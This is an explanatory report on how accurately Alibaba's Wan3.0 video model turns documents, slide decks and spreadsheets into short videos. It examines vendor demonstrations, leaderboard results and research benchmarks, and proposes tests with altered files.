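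An unusual detail, especially a mistake, would be stronger evidence. If the encyclopedia page contained an error found nowhere else and the cartoon repeated it, the page would almost certainly be the source. Mapmakers have drawn streets that don't exist to catch copiers in the same way.

Atlas Cloud measured the cartoon at 25.03 seconds and noticed that Wang Wei's cap changes from black to pale blue between shots. This continuity error is unrelated to whether the model read the article, and Atlas Cloud doesn't report checking the cartoon's facts against the page.

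Atlas Cloud describes another Alibaba demonstration, in which a webpage about quantum mechanics becomes a 30-second explainer with a presenter and captions. It has the same weakness as the Wang Wei example, because a model could have learned the subject in training rather than from the page.

Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 for Enterprise Workflow* features an Alibaba film made from a skincare proposal under the name SERA. A model's training data is unlikely to include a company's proposal, so correct product details would be strong evidence that the model used the document. But viewers can't see what the proposal said, as Atlas Cloud points out in its article on the spreadsheet film. They can't tell from how good the film looks whether it is completely faithful or largely invented.

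### A test with and without the file

A tester could check whether the file makes a difference by sending the same prompt three times, once with the original file, once without a file, and once with a copy of the file with one figure changed.

Suppose a slide in the glasses deck gives the weight as 45 grams, and the altered deck changes it to 73. The prompt should request a video that gives the glasses' weight on screen and aloud, but should not include the number. If videos made from the original deck give 45 grams, those made from the altered deck give 73, and those made without a deck give various weights or none, the figure comes from the file.

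Other outcomes are possible:

| Original file | No file | Altered file | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Various or none | 73 | The figure comes from the altered part of the file |
| 45 | 45 | 45 | The figure comes from the prompt or from training |
| 45 | Various or none | 45 | The figure also appears elsewhere in the file, perhaps in a picture |
| Various | Various | Various | The model doesn't read the figure, or reads it and then draws it wrongly |

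The narration helps with the last case. If the narrator says "seventy-three grams" while the screen shows a garbled number, the service has read the number from the file but drawn it badly. The two weights should also look and sound quite different. If they were 45 and 46, a badly drawn digit could be mistaken for the altered figure.

The other settings have to stay the same. The default aspect ratio depends on the inputs, so the tester should fix it as well as the length. The tester should do one set of runs with prompt rewriting off and another with it on, because most people will leave it on.

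Alibaba Cloud's API also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during generation so that a user can reproduce a result. The tester should use the same set of seeds for all three versions. One run of each isn't enough, because a model may show the right weight with one seed and the wrong weight with another. It would also help if the person recording the figures didn't know which version each video came from.

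How many runs the tester needs depends on the question. To show that Wan3.0 can use the file at all, a few may do, since a model without the altered deck has little reason to choose 73 grams. Measuring how reliably it does so takes many more. If the model gets the figure wrong in a share e of all videos, the chance of n correct videos in a row is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A model that fails in 26% of runs would still get ten in a row right about one time in 20, so ten good videos can't rule out a failure rate of about a quarter. By the same standard, thirty good videos would rule out failure rates above about 10%.

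For a webpage, the tester would save a copy, change one fact and post the copy at a new public address. A page about an invented subject, such as a poet who never existed, would be even better, because a cartoon with the right birthplace and poems could only have come from that page.

Alibaba's spreadsheet prompt allows a quicker check. A tester could send the prompt exactly as printed, without the workbook. If the opening still showed $1,580, $3,460 and +45.7%, the workbook would have been unnecessary for those figures. The tester could then send the same prompt with a workbook that has a different total for June, to see whether Wan3.0 follows the prompt or the workbook.

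No published test of Wan3.0 with the file removed or altered had come to light by early December 2026. Alibaba Cloud, Runware and Atlas Cloud report none, although sellers of the model could easily run one. Atlas Cloud's remake comes closest, but it used other models, so it shows only that typed figures can be enough.

### How companies choose their examples

Even a convincing demonstration can come from an unreliable model if the company picks the best of many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

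1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that gets a video right one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one good video in ten attempts. A customer who saw only a good one might expect every request to work, but four out of five would fail.

Alibaba Cloud and Runware don't say how many videos they made for each example or how they chose the ones they published. Neither shows a failed attempt next to a successful one. Their sample requests also leave out the seed, so outsiders can't regenerate the published videos and can only compare them with new results from the same requests.

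Choosing the best attempts is normal in a product guide, and there's no evidence that Alibaba discarded an unusual number of failures. The spreadsheet film may even be evidence that it didn't. If Atlas Cloud read the film correctly, Alibaba published it with a garbled market name and a wrong total, so it can't have been selecting strictly for accuracy. It may have chosen the film for its looks, or nobody may have checked the numbers.

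A company has every reason to show its product at its best, so errors in its own demonstration are more informative than successes, which may be the best of fifty attempts. Customers who send Wan3.0 a similar workbook and similarly crowded charts should therefore expect mistakes at least as often as in the film. The published examples are more encouraging for simpler requests, such as three large figures on a white background, but they don't show how often Wan3.0 gets even those right.

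## What Alibaba reported about accuracy and what outside tests found

Gigazine, a Japanese news site, wrote in a headline that Wan3.0 had become much more accurate at analysing information. The article gives no figure, and it's unclear what Alibaba could have compared the new model with, because no earlier Wan model accepted files or webpages. Alibaba could have given Wan2.7 and Wan3.0 the same data-heavy prompts and counted the mistakes, but press reports of its August announcements mention no such test.

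The claim may go back to Alibaba's publicity for the public test. 第一财经 reported on 7 August that Wan3.0 can read structured information such as documents and slides, and that it aims to reproduce both real scenes and digital information precisely. The Chinese word for "aims", 力求, describes an effort, but a translator or headline writer could easily have turned it into an achievement.

第一财经's page lists "advertisement" and "Alibaba Cloud" among its keywords, and 凤凰网科技's report from the previous day uses some of the same phrases. Both probably draw on the same text from Alibaba, so their agreement adds little evidence.

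### Four claims without test results

In August, Alibaba made four claims relevant to how faithfully Wan3.0's videos follow their source material. The press reports give no score, comparison model or test set for any of them.

| Claim | What Alibaba said | What a test could count |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Wan3.0 reads structured material such as documents and slides | Facts in the video that match the file |
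| Following instructions | This is a strength, and it improved further before the launch | Requested elements that appear in the video |
| Charts and data | They look better | Viewers who prefer the new charts to Wan2.7's |
| Consistency | Characters, props, sound, spatial relations and style stay stable | Objects that change between shots |

The first claim, essentially that the feature exists, is the most modest. The claim about charts covers how they look, not whether their bars are the right height.

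According to The Next Web, Alibaba said at the launch that motion graphics (animated text and charts) are among the things Wan3.0 keeps consistent. Consistent graphics can still be incorrect, since a chart can show the same wrong total throughout a shot. For a product, though, consistency is part of matching the source. If a pair of glasses changes shape between shots, at least one of the shapes must be wrong.

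Alibaba says that instruction following, consistency, sound and editing all improved during the public test, according to 凤凰网科技's launch report, *阿里云视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线，单次可生成30秒视频* (2026). The service customers use now may therefore differ from the one that made the early demonstrations. For example, Alibaba's film of the sales workbook, with its garbled chart labels, dates from the public test. The launch version might do better with the same request, but Alibaba gave no figures for the improvement, so the only way to find out is to run the request again.

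### The admitted weakness in on-screen text

第一财经's report also acknowledges that Wan3.0 still has room for improvement in sound quality and in the accuracy of text, which most likely means words and numbers in the picture. If this criticism came from Alibaba, as much of the article seems to, it deserves more trust than the praise around it, since companies rarely invent faults in their own products. 凤凰网科技's shorter report of the public test leaves this criticism out.

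The improvements Alibaba listed at the launch included sound quality but not text accuracy. The company may have improved text accuracy anyway, but if it had solved the problem, it would have had good reason to mention it.

This weakness may not matter much in a short drama, where viewers might not notice a garbled shop sign in the background, but it is more serious in a video made from a spreadsheet or a report, where the text carries most of the information.

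Errors in numbers are also harder for viewers to correct than errors in words. A viewer who reads "Southeasta" on a sales chart can guess what it should be, because ordinary language contains more letters than a reader needs. Swapping two digits still produces a valid number, so the viewer has no similar way to work out the right one.

The risk of an error grows with the number of figures in a video. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n figures are right is the accuracy per figure raised to the power n. The table applies this formula to videos with three, 12 and 34 figures. Alibaba's prompt for the sales film specifies 34.

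| Accuracy per figure | All 3 right | All 12 right | All 34 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 54% | 17% |
| 98% | 94% | 78% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 96.7% |

If 98% of figures were correct and errors were independent, about half of all videos with 34 figures would contain at least one mistake. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. Small labels probably fail more often than large headlines, and a crowded chart can go wrong in several places at once. An accuracy percentage from Alibaba would be of little use to customers unless they knew whether it referred to characters, figures or whole videos. With 99% of digits correct, for example, only about 96% of four-digit numbers would be correct, again assuming independent errors.

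### A published evaluation of still images

In April 2026, the Wan team reported a human evaluation of Wan2.7-Image, its still-image model, that included presentation slides. Slides combine headings, figures and layout, so this test is closer to office work than one using landscapes or portraits. It also suggests that Alibaba has the means to run a similar evaluation for Wan3.0.

The results for Wan2.7-Image don't carry over to Wan3.0, however. An image model draws a number once, while a video model has to keep it readable from frame to frame, often as a chart grows or slides across the screen. A five-second shot at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. Wan3.0 is also newer, and its text could be better or worse than the earlier image model's.

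People who rate a slide by eye also can't tell whether its figures match the source.

### Where Wan3.0 ranks among video models

When Wan3.0 launched on 24 August, The Next Web wrote that it had no independent benchmark results yet, so the only support for claims about its quality was Alibaba's word. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* (2026) gave the same caution about consistency, facial expressions and voices. By mid-November, several outside rankings included the model.

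| Ranking | Date (2026) | Method | Wan3.0's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, video editing with sound | August | Votes | First, with 1,189 ± 7 points from 5,225 votes |
| Arena, video | 31 August to 6 September | Votes | Top three |
| SuperCLUE, image to video | 23 October | Scores on set tasks | 66.63 points, second among Chinese models |
| Arena, video | 9 to 15 November | Votes | Eighth |

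The first result comes second-hand from Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena*, which credits it to the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Atlas Cloud was selling Wan3.0 at a 20% discount in the same article, so it had an interest in a flattering result. The numbers are still plausible, because the 7-point margin Atlas Cloud gives is close to the 8 or 9 points for models with between 5,000 and 6,000 votes in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

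These points are Elo ratings, a system that chess players also use. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that viewers prefer model A's clip to model B's is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. In the image-to-video table from 24 August, Wan2.7 had 1,085 points and Wan2.6 had 892. The gap of 193 means that viewers would choose Wan2.7's clip about 75% of the time. A similar figure for Wan3.0 against Wan2.7 would have given Alibaba's talk of improvement some support, but Wan3.0 wasn't yet in that table.

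Arena, a website where people vote on the work of AI models without knowing which model made it, added Wan3.0 to its video ranking soon after the launch. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results, reported that Wan3.0 entered the ranking in the top three. By mid-November it had fallen to eighth, just behind two versions of ByteDance's Seedance, according to that week's edition.

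The model could have fallen in the ranking without getting worse, because ratings depend on the competition and several rivals had new versions by then. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, an article from the Chinese technology press, mentions that Kling 4.0 became generally available on 15 October and that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash reached the top of two Arena rankings on 5 November. IT之家 also counts models as tied when their scores lie within the margin of error, so eighth place may not differ much from sixth.

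SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark project, tests models on tasks that start from an image. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports that Wan3.0 scored 68.51 for basic abilities and 64.75 for applications, which average to its total of 66.63. MiniMax H3, the leading Chinese model, scored slightly lower on basic abilities but 11 points higher on applications.

Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63, and Wan3.0's lead over it may come entirely from how SuperCLUE scored blocked tasks. A model got zero points when restrictions on real people, length or content stopped it from completing a task, and this happened to Seedance 2.5. If all tasks counted equally and only 3% of Seedance's results were such zeros, its average on the remaining tasks would match Wan3.0's.

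### Why preference votes miss factual errors

In a typical video ranking, voters see two clips and pick the better one. In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, both clips come from the same text prompt, and voters don't know which model made which. In the image-to-video ranking, both clips start from the same picture. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* shows that the company was still using prompts and preference votes in late November to rank downloadable models, which don't include Wan3.0.

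None of these comparisons involves a spreadsheet, slide deck or webpage. Even if the clips came from a file, voters would have to see the file to know which clip was accurate.

Suppose two models turn the same workbooks into short films. Model A gets every figure right in 95% of its films and model B in only 60%, but B's films look a little better. Voters who can't see the workbooks might prefer B in 55% of pairs. The formula above would then rate B about 35 points higher than A, despite its more frequent errors.

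Votes are of some use for judging on-screen text. Anyone can notice a meaningless word or a vertical axis with impossible numbers, so a model that often makes such errors should lose some votes when prompts ask for text. Voters may also favor a model that follows prompts closely, and such a model should be better at copying figures that the user has typed. But a model would lose no votes for a wrong number that is cleanly rendered.

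The editing ranking comes closest to measuring fidelity. According to Atlas Cloud, voters choose the result that better follows the task, which is usually to change one thing in an existing clip and leave the rest alone. A model that does this well can preserve what it receives as video, which is encouraging for a company that wants to keep a product's appearance. But a model that can copy a lamp from one clip to another may still be unable to find the lamp's price in a 20-slide deck.

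### A comparison by journalists

In a DoNews article published on 15 November, 魏琳华 compared Wan3.0, Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview on the same prompts to find out which model would most reliably produce a usable video. The table shows how Wan3.0 did in six of the tasks.

| Task | Wan3.0's result |
|---|---|
| Fight in an office | A slap became a punch, and a pair of glasses flew off unnaturally |
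| Rapid changes of emotion | Good at first, but the final bitter smile looked more like resignation |
| Street scene with reference images | The closest match to the supplied objects |
| Dance with nine moves | Essentially all nine moves |
| Eating spaghetti | The fork only pretended to wind noodles that were already wound |
| Newton's cradle (a row of hanging steel balls) | The balls moved slowly and in the wrong directions |

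For the street scene, the journalist supplied a voice recording and pictures of three people, electronic scales, a magnet and a watermelon. Wan3.0 was the only model to reproduce the parasol exactly, and it got the scales and magnet right. But the melon's flesh changed from white to red during the clip.

Of these tasks, the one with the scales comes closest to testing how the models handle numbers. The prompt asked for a close-up of a red "15.8" on the display. Kling 4.0 changed the number, while DoNews reports no error in Wan3.0's scales. This was much easier than a chart with 18 labels, since there was only one number, which was in the prompt and apparently in the reference picture too.

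The results give some support to Alibaba's claim about consistency, at least for objects with their own reference images. The evidence on instruction following is mixed, since Wan3.0 managed a sequence of nine dance moves but turned a slap into a punch. Its trouble with noodles and steel balls matters less for business videos, except those that need to show foods like pasta or how a machine works.

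DoNews describes one result per model for each task, so another attempt might have ranked the four models differently. The journalist complains that testing just a few videos cost 100 yuan, which helps explain why such comparisons tend to be small.

### The evidence on files

None of these rankings or tasks used document or webpage input, so they provide no independent measure of how accurately Wan3.0 turns a file into a video. The resellers' material is useful only as a starting point for further testing, because Runware's examples contain no on-screen text and Atlas Cloud's study of the sales film covers a single video.

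AI-Driven Lab ran an outside test of Wan3.0 in August, using a slide deck about smart glasses. According to Atlas Cloud, the video showed the figures of 45 grams, 12 hours and 55 degrees correctly, and the closing slogan had no wrong characters. But the glasses changed from thick frames to rimless ones and then to a third shape.

Atlas Cloud doesn't reproduce the prompt, so the slogan may have come from the prompt rather than the deck. Alibaba's sample deck is also about smart glasses. If AI-Driven Lab used that deck, its test would show that a published example works for someone else, but would be weaker evidence of how well Wan3.0 handles a company's own slides.

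Three correct figures are also too few to establish reliability. The opening numbers in Alibaba's sales film were correct too, so both films suggest that Wan3.0 can show a few prominent figures correctly. Wan3.0 failed on crowded charts in the sales film, and there is no sign that the smart-glasses film contained any.

People had to apply for access during the public test, which limited early testing. Others will have tried their own files since the launch, and some may have published their results.

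The scales and magnet in DoNews' street scene, which had their own reference pictures, kept their appearance, while the glasses changed shape. The two tests differ in too many ways to prove that the reference pictures were the reason, but a company could easily check by making the same film from its deck with and without separate photographs of the product.

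## What experiments on document-to-video systems have measured

Software can assemble a video from a document by laying out its text and pictures on slides, drawing charts with code, adding synthetic narration and joining the parts into a video file. A pair of glasses keeps the same shape throughout an assembled video if the software copies the photograph from the slide deck into every shot. In direct generation, a generative model makes every pixel, including the text and charts. Alibaba's sales film has garbled labels, including a misspelling of "Southeast Asia", which suggests that Wan3.0 generates even charts directly, since ordinary charting software doesn't misspell labels.

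### One bar chart, two methods

Alibaba's sales workbook gives North America's sales as 420 in January and 1,260 in June. Charting software multiplies each value by a fixed scale. On a chart 600 pixels tall with an axis that ends at 1,500, a value v gets a bar of height

h = 600 · v / 1,500

January's bar is 168 pixels tall and June's is 504, exactly three times as tall. The software then uses a font to draw "1,260" above June's bar. It does the same in every frame, so the label can't change to 1,280 partway through an animation.

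A video generator learns from its training videos that bar charts contain rectangles with short labels above them. The basic method has no step that calculates that June's bar should be three times as tall as January's, or that compares a bar with its label, so the chart may come out right but isn't guaranteed to.

Code guarantees only that the video shows the number the code receives. If a language model writes the code and picks the wrong column, every frame will show the wrong figure. But a person can find the mistake in the code, correct it and render the video again with everything else unchanged. Atlas Cloud points out that changing one figure in a Wan3.0 video means regenerating the whole video.

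Direct generation can show people, products and scenes that the file doesn't contain. If a deck about a desk lamp has three product photographs and a table of specifications, assembled video can zoom in on the photographs, animate the table, or add stock footage of a different lamp. Wan3.0 can show a student pulling the lamp's arm down over a book at night.

### From URL2Video to language models

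*Experimenting with Automatic Video Creation from a Web Page* (Chi and Essa, 2020) describes URL2Video, an early Google prototype that assembled short advertisements from webpages. It collected a page's headings, text, pictures and clips, along with their fonts and colours, and grouped related items, such as a product photograph and its description. It then gave each group a priority score based on size, position and role in the page's code, with large groups near the top of the page scoring highest.

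The user chose the length and shape of the video, and the program looked for the best selection that would fit. In simplified form, if group i has priority p_i and needs t_i seconds, the program chooses the set of groups S that gives the largest value of

Σ p_i, subject to Σ t_i ≤ T

where both sums run over the groups in S and T is the length of the video. Sun and Panovich (2020), in *Automatic Video Creation From a Web Page*, call the method constraint programming, meaning that software searches for an arrangement that satisfies a set of rules. In one example, URL2Video turned Google's introduction to its search engine into a 12-second video. Users could then reorder the shots or change the fonts and colours.

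Google tried the URL2Video prototype with its own designers and reported that it gave them a useful starting point. The study did not assess accuracy. Because URL2Video reused the page's words and pictures, it was unlikely to misquote a price. It could more easily leave out something important, such as a safety warning in small print at the bottom.

Newer systems use language models to select and rewrite the content. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PresentAgent*, present a system that works in four steps:

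1. A language model divides the document into topics and plans an outline.
2. The system fits each topic to a slide layout and fills in the text and pictures.
3. A language model writes a spoken script for each slide, and a speech program reads it aloud.
4. Video software shows each slide for as long as its narration lasts.

The letters on the slides are always well formed because they come from a font, but the language model can misstate a fact when it rewrites the document. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for scientists, lists newer systems such as Preacher and PresentAgent-2. It still describes video as one of the hardest formats for presenting a paper, partly because slides, subtitles and speech must stay coordinated.

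### A quiz answered from the video alone

To measure how much of a document's content a video conveys, researchers write questions about the document and give them to a viewer, usually an AI model, that sees only the video. For the lamp deck, one question might be whether the guarantee lasts one, two, three or five years. If the video leaves out the guarantee, the viewer has to guess and will be right about a quarter of the time.

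Suppose the viewer learns the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random. With four options per question, the expected score s is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

*Paper2Video* (Zhu, Lin and Shou, 2025) used such a quiz on 101 AI research papers averaging almost 29 pages, each with a recorded talk by its authors. A language model wrote questions about each paper's details and main ideas, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them after watching each video.

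The study compared the authors' talks with videos from two direct generators, Alibaba's Wan2.2 and Google's Veo 3, and two assembled systems, PresentAgent and the researchers' own PaperTalker. PaperTalker writes its slides in LaTeX, a typesetting language. If a slide overflows, PaperTalker tries several font and picture sizes, and an AI model picks the best-looking version. The system then adds subtitles, a moving cursor, and a synthetic presenter with the author's face and voice.

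| Video | Average length | Score on details | Details, corrected for guessing | Score on main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 4 seconds | 25.1% | 0% | 55.1% |
| Veo 3 | 8 seconds | 36.7% | 16% | 58.5% |
| PresentAgent | 7 min 10 s | 54.8% | 40% | 65.4% |
| Authors' talks | 6 min 15 s | 73.8% | 65% | 90.8% |
| PaperTalker | 3 min 54 s | 84.2% | 79% | 95.1% |

Wan2.2's score on details is what random guessing would produce. But the comparison was hardly fair, because a silent four-second clip can't hold as much information as several minutes of narrated slides. The two generators also received only a prompt based on the paper, not the paper itself.

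Wan2.2's clips scored 55% on the quiz's questions about main ideas, more than twice the rate for guessing, even though four silent seconds can't explain a 29-page paper. The AI viewer could probably work out many answers without the video, from the wording of the options or from what it already knew about AI research. Its score with no clip to watch would be a better baseline than guessing. This problem should be smaller with a company's unpublished sales figures, which the viewer is unlikely to know.

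PaperTalker's lead over the authors' talks doesn't prove that it explains papers better than they do. Speakers often leave out details on purpose, while the quiz rewards every detail on a slide. An AI viewer can also take in a crowded slide more easily than a person can. Zhu and colleagues designed both the quiz and PaperTalker. When ten people ranked videos for a sample of ten papers, they put the authors' talks first and PaperTalker second.

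The synthetic presenter made little difference to quiz scores. A version of PaperTalker without the presenter or cursor scored 83.5% on questions about details. Leaving out the presenter cut the average production time from 48 minutes to about 16.

Shi and colleagues ran a much smaller quiz. They collected 30 documents with matching human-made videos, but their results cover only five, with five questions each. The human-made videos scored 56% (14 of 25 answers correct), and the two best versions of PresentAgent each scored 64% (16 of 25). A difference of two answers is too small to show which is better. The experiment didn't include a direct generator.

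### Coverage, correctness and understanding

A video with no errors can still lead to a low quiz score. Suppose a quiz has 20 questions about the lamp deck, and a 30-second video presents four of the facts correctly and omits the rest. The viewer would answer four questions from the video and guess about four of the other 16 correctly, for a score of 40%, even though the video's source fidelity would be perfect.

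A quiz therefore mostly measures coverage, the share of the source's information that reaches the viewer. For short videos, a second measure matters at least as much:

correctness = correct statements in the video / all statements in the video

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation*, checked the factual accuracy of videos from nine direct generators. They used 54 short requests for videos of about a minute, such as how to set up mobile service on a Google Pixel 10 phone. For most of the generators, a language model first planned the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro then listed the factual claims in each finished video and judged their accuracy from its own knowledge.

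The average share of correct claims ranged from 46.5% for LongLive 1.0 to 86.8% for MiniMax H3. Wan2.2 scored 73.1%, and the study didn't include Wan3.0. One realistic-looking video showed a physical SIM card going into the Pixel, although the correct procedure used only software.

The generators had no document to work from, so their mistakes came from missing knowledge that a file could have supplied. The study is more useful for showing that a video's appearance is a poor guide to its accuracy. The three models built for long videos had some of the lowest correctness scores but scored highest on several measures of visual quality. Wang and Chen's automatic measure isn't fully reliable either. It matched people's choice of the more factual of two videos about 71% of the time.

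A video may cover a subject well and get the facts right but still not help people understand it. In *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026) tested this with human viewers. For each of 20 research papers, they used one human-made talk and six generated videos that differed in content and delivery. Some left out background knowledge or presented ideas in a confusing order, while others had crowded slides or poor pacing. Three people who had passed a test of the necessary background knowledge watched each of the 140 videos and answered questions about the paper.

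The researchers also describe two videos about the same paper that scored 87% and 88% on the type of quiz used in Paper2Video. One only named the parts of a system, slide by slide, while the other explained what problem the parts solved and why they worked. An automatic measure that Mondal and colleagues developed to assess how well a video teaches rated the first video low and the second high.

Their measure checks each step of an explanation separately, including whether it matches the source. This would also be useful for business videos. If a deck reports that sales tripled during an advertising campaign, a narrator might say that the campaign tripled sales. The number would be right, but the deck wouldn't support the causal claim.

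### Wan3.0's results on on-screen text

*VTR-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports a controlled test of on-screen text that included Wan3.0. The researchers wrote 300 prompts for scenes such as advertisements, science demonstrations and app screens. Each prompt specified the exact words to show and where to put them, such as on a package or a notice board. Eleven models then generated ten-second videos from the prompts.

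An AI model transcribed the text in each video, and software compared it with the words in the prompt. The main measure was the word error rate:

error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words requested

If the prompt asks for "Only €89 until Friday" and the video shows "Only €98 until", one of the four words is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 0.5. The researchers capped the rate at 1 for each video and limited how many extra words could count. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

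| Model | Word error rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Wan3.0 | 0.250 |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.447 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.641 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 0.880 |
| Vidu Q3 | 0.950 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.979 |
| Wan2.2 (5B version) | 0.996 |

Wan3.0 did much better than its rivals, with the lowest error rate in all five categories, from 0.206 for science to 0.340 for culture. It still made about one error for every four words, which supports Alibaba's admission during the public test that text accuracy needed work. The small version of Wan2.2 got almost everything wrong, so its score would have been a very poor guide to Wan3.0's.

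Half of the prompts asked for more than 100 words of text in ten seconds, far more than most advertisements contain. Wan3.0 ran at 720p, below its default of 1080p. A higher resolution reduced MiniMax H3's errors and might help Wan3.0 too, since small or blurry letters were the most common causes of unreadable text across the models.

In other ways the test was lenient. The AI model transcribed each piece of text from the moment it was clearest, so a price that was right for one second and then became distorted could still count as correct. The error rate also counts a wrong price and a misspelled adjective the same way, so it can't show how often Wan3.0 gets numbers right.

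The test also did not cover charts specifically. The instructions for reviewing the prompts excluded scenes that were only a slide, a dashboard or a poster, but a video made from an office file may consist largely of such scenes. Wan3.0 might do better with large text on a plain background than with writing on objects, and worse with the small labels of a crowded chart.

Qwen3.8-27B, the model that transcribed the text, also comes from Alibaba. To check its transcriptions, Huang and colleagues had three people assess the text in 100 of the videos. The error rates from the people and the model differed by about 0.04 on average, much less than the gap of almost 0.2 between Wan3.0 and MiniMax H3. Bias in the transcription is therefore unlikely to explain Wan3.0's lead.

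The researchers also reduced errors without retraining the video model. An image model drew the opening frame, a second model checked its text, and the system revised the frame before MiniMax H3 animated it. The system also reviewed the finished videos and could try again. These steps lowered MiniMax H3's error rate from 0.447 to 0.302. Wan3.0 users could try this too, but not in a request with a file or link.

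### Numbers and charts

*IGenBench* (January 2026), a benchmark, tested ten image models on infographics. An AI model answered a list of questions about each infographic to check whether its elements were right. The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 90% of the checks overall, but only 84% of those on whether the data were complete. On average, the ten models passed 21% of the completeness checks.

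Image models have probably improved since then, so these scores may understate what current ones can do. The scores also come from still pictures, while a video model has to keep a chart correct as it moves. But the image models' trouble with data matches the chart errors in Alibaba's sales film.

Drawing charts with code can cause other problems. For *DATAREEL*, Mahbub, Aziz and colleagues (2026) collected 328 short chart animations from 14 YouTube channels and asked eight AI models to create similar ones. Each model had to write code for the animation from a data table, a message to convey, a length and a picture of the desired style. The share of animations with code errors ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.8% for the smallest Qwen model.

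Code that ran without errors could still produce a poor video. Some charts didn't move, some animations started long after the matching subtitle, and labels overlapped or ran off the edge of the picture.

Mahbub and colleagues divided the work between four AI agents: one planned the video, one checked the plan, one wrote the code and one reviewed the result. In 150 comparisons with videos from a single model, one human judge preferred the four agents' version 111 times and the other preferred it 108 times.

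The study also found errors in reading chart data, before any drawing began. YouTube channels rarely publish the tables behind their charts, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the values from screenshots. They checked 50 of these tables and found that 44 were exactly right and the other six had one or two values that were off by 1% to 5%. If Wan3.0 reads charts in slides as pictures, it could make similar mistakes, and neither a better chart generator nor charting code would correct them.

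Benchmarks usually test either direct generation or code-based video, but not both. *Code2Video-Compass* (2026), a benchmark from October, lists them as separate families with their own tests. Scores from the two families aren't directly comparable because the models had different tasks.

### Other products that turn documents into video

Google's NotebookLM also makes videos from users' documents. According to Mondal and colleagues, it offers limited ways to adapt a video to a particular goal or viewer, and its success depends mainly on how faithfully the video follows the source. That makes it better suited to explaining a report than to advertising a product.

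Atlas Cloud compared Wan3.0 with three other commercial products in August. Kapwing places a document's text on a timeline for the user to edit, Pictory matches stock footage to a script, and Powtoon uses animated templates with optional on-screen presenters. All three assemble their videos, whose length depends on the project and isn't capped at 30 seconds. These products may have gained features since.

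A training course or a summary of a long report needs several minutes, which favours assembled video, while Wan3.0 is a more natural choice for a short film of a product in use. A company can also combine the two methods. For the lamp, Wan3.0 could generate the scene with the student but without on-screen text, and ordinary editing software could add the price and a chart from the spreadsheet, so that these figures never pass through the video generator.

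### Applying the results to Wan3.0

Of these studies, only VTR-Bench tested Wan3.0, and it used text prompts without files. Its result applies directly to users who type a lot of text into the prompt and want that text to appear in the video. VTR-Bench did not test whether Wan3.0 finds the right facts in a slide deck or how it uses them.

Wan2.2's quiz score is an even weaker guide to Wan3.0's performance, because Wan3.0 can narrate and make videos more than seven times as long as the clips in that study. Length will still limit its coverage, since PaperTalker's average video was almost eight times as long as Wan3.0's maximum. Even if Wan3.0 made no mistakes, its video about a 29-page paper would probably contain answers to fewer questions than PaperTalker's.

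Sales decks also contain fewer words than research papers, and somebody has already reduced the content to headings and key figures, so a system has less to leave out. But a deck may include a logo and a product that have to look right, and the quizzes don't check for that.

A fairer experiment would test Wan3.0 and an assembled system on the same sales decks, with the same instructions and 30-second limit. People with access to the decks would check every figure and product in the videos, and a separate quiz would measure coverage. Some decks should contain altered figures, to confirm that the facts come from the file. The assembled system would probably make fewer mistakes with numbers, but the experiment could show how large the difference is and whether it disappears when a video needs only two or three figures.

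## Commercial uses, costs and legal duties

Alibaba intends people to use document input for four kinds of office video: advertisements from product slides, lessons from training material, animated charts from spreadsheets, and narrated summaries of reports. 凤凰网科技 and 第一财经 listed much the same uses when the public test opened. Atlas Cloud found all four in Alibaba's handbook for creators, but found no official demonstration of a report summary.

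### What an error would cost

| Use | Example of a costly error | Who should check the video |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | A price below the real one | Someone with the product and the current price list |
| Lesson | Safety steps in the wrong order | A teacher or trainer who knows the subject |
| Animated chart | A wrong total or unit | Someone with the spreadsheet open |
| Report summary | A good result without the bad news that explains it | Someone who has read the whole report |

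Suppose the desk lamp costs €89 but the advertisement shows €79. If the company honours the lower price for 500 buyers, it loses €5,000, far more than it paid for the video. The advertisement may also break the law, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats false information about a product's price or main characteristics as misleading if it is likely to change what people buy.

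The person checking an advertisement should compare every price, measurement and offer date with current records, and the product in each shot with photographs. They should also check invented scenes. If Wan3.0 places the lamp beside a bath, viewers may assume the lamp is safe there, even if the deck warns against putting it near one.

A mistake in a lesson can go unnoticed for a long time, because pupils don't yet know the right answer. In workplace training, it could injure someone. In a clip about cleaning a slicing machine, the narrator might correctly tell workers to unplug it first while the picture shows a hand reaching towards a moving blade. A trainer could watch the clip without sound and then listen to it without the picture, so that correct narration doesn't distract from a wrong image.

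For a history lesson, the model also has to invent any details the source lacks, such as clothes and furniture. A teacher should check that these suit the period.

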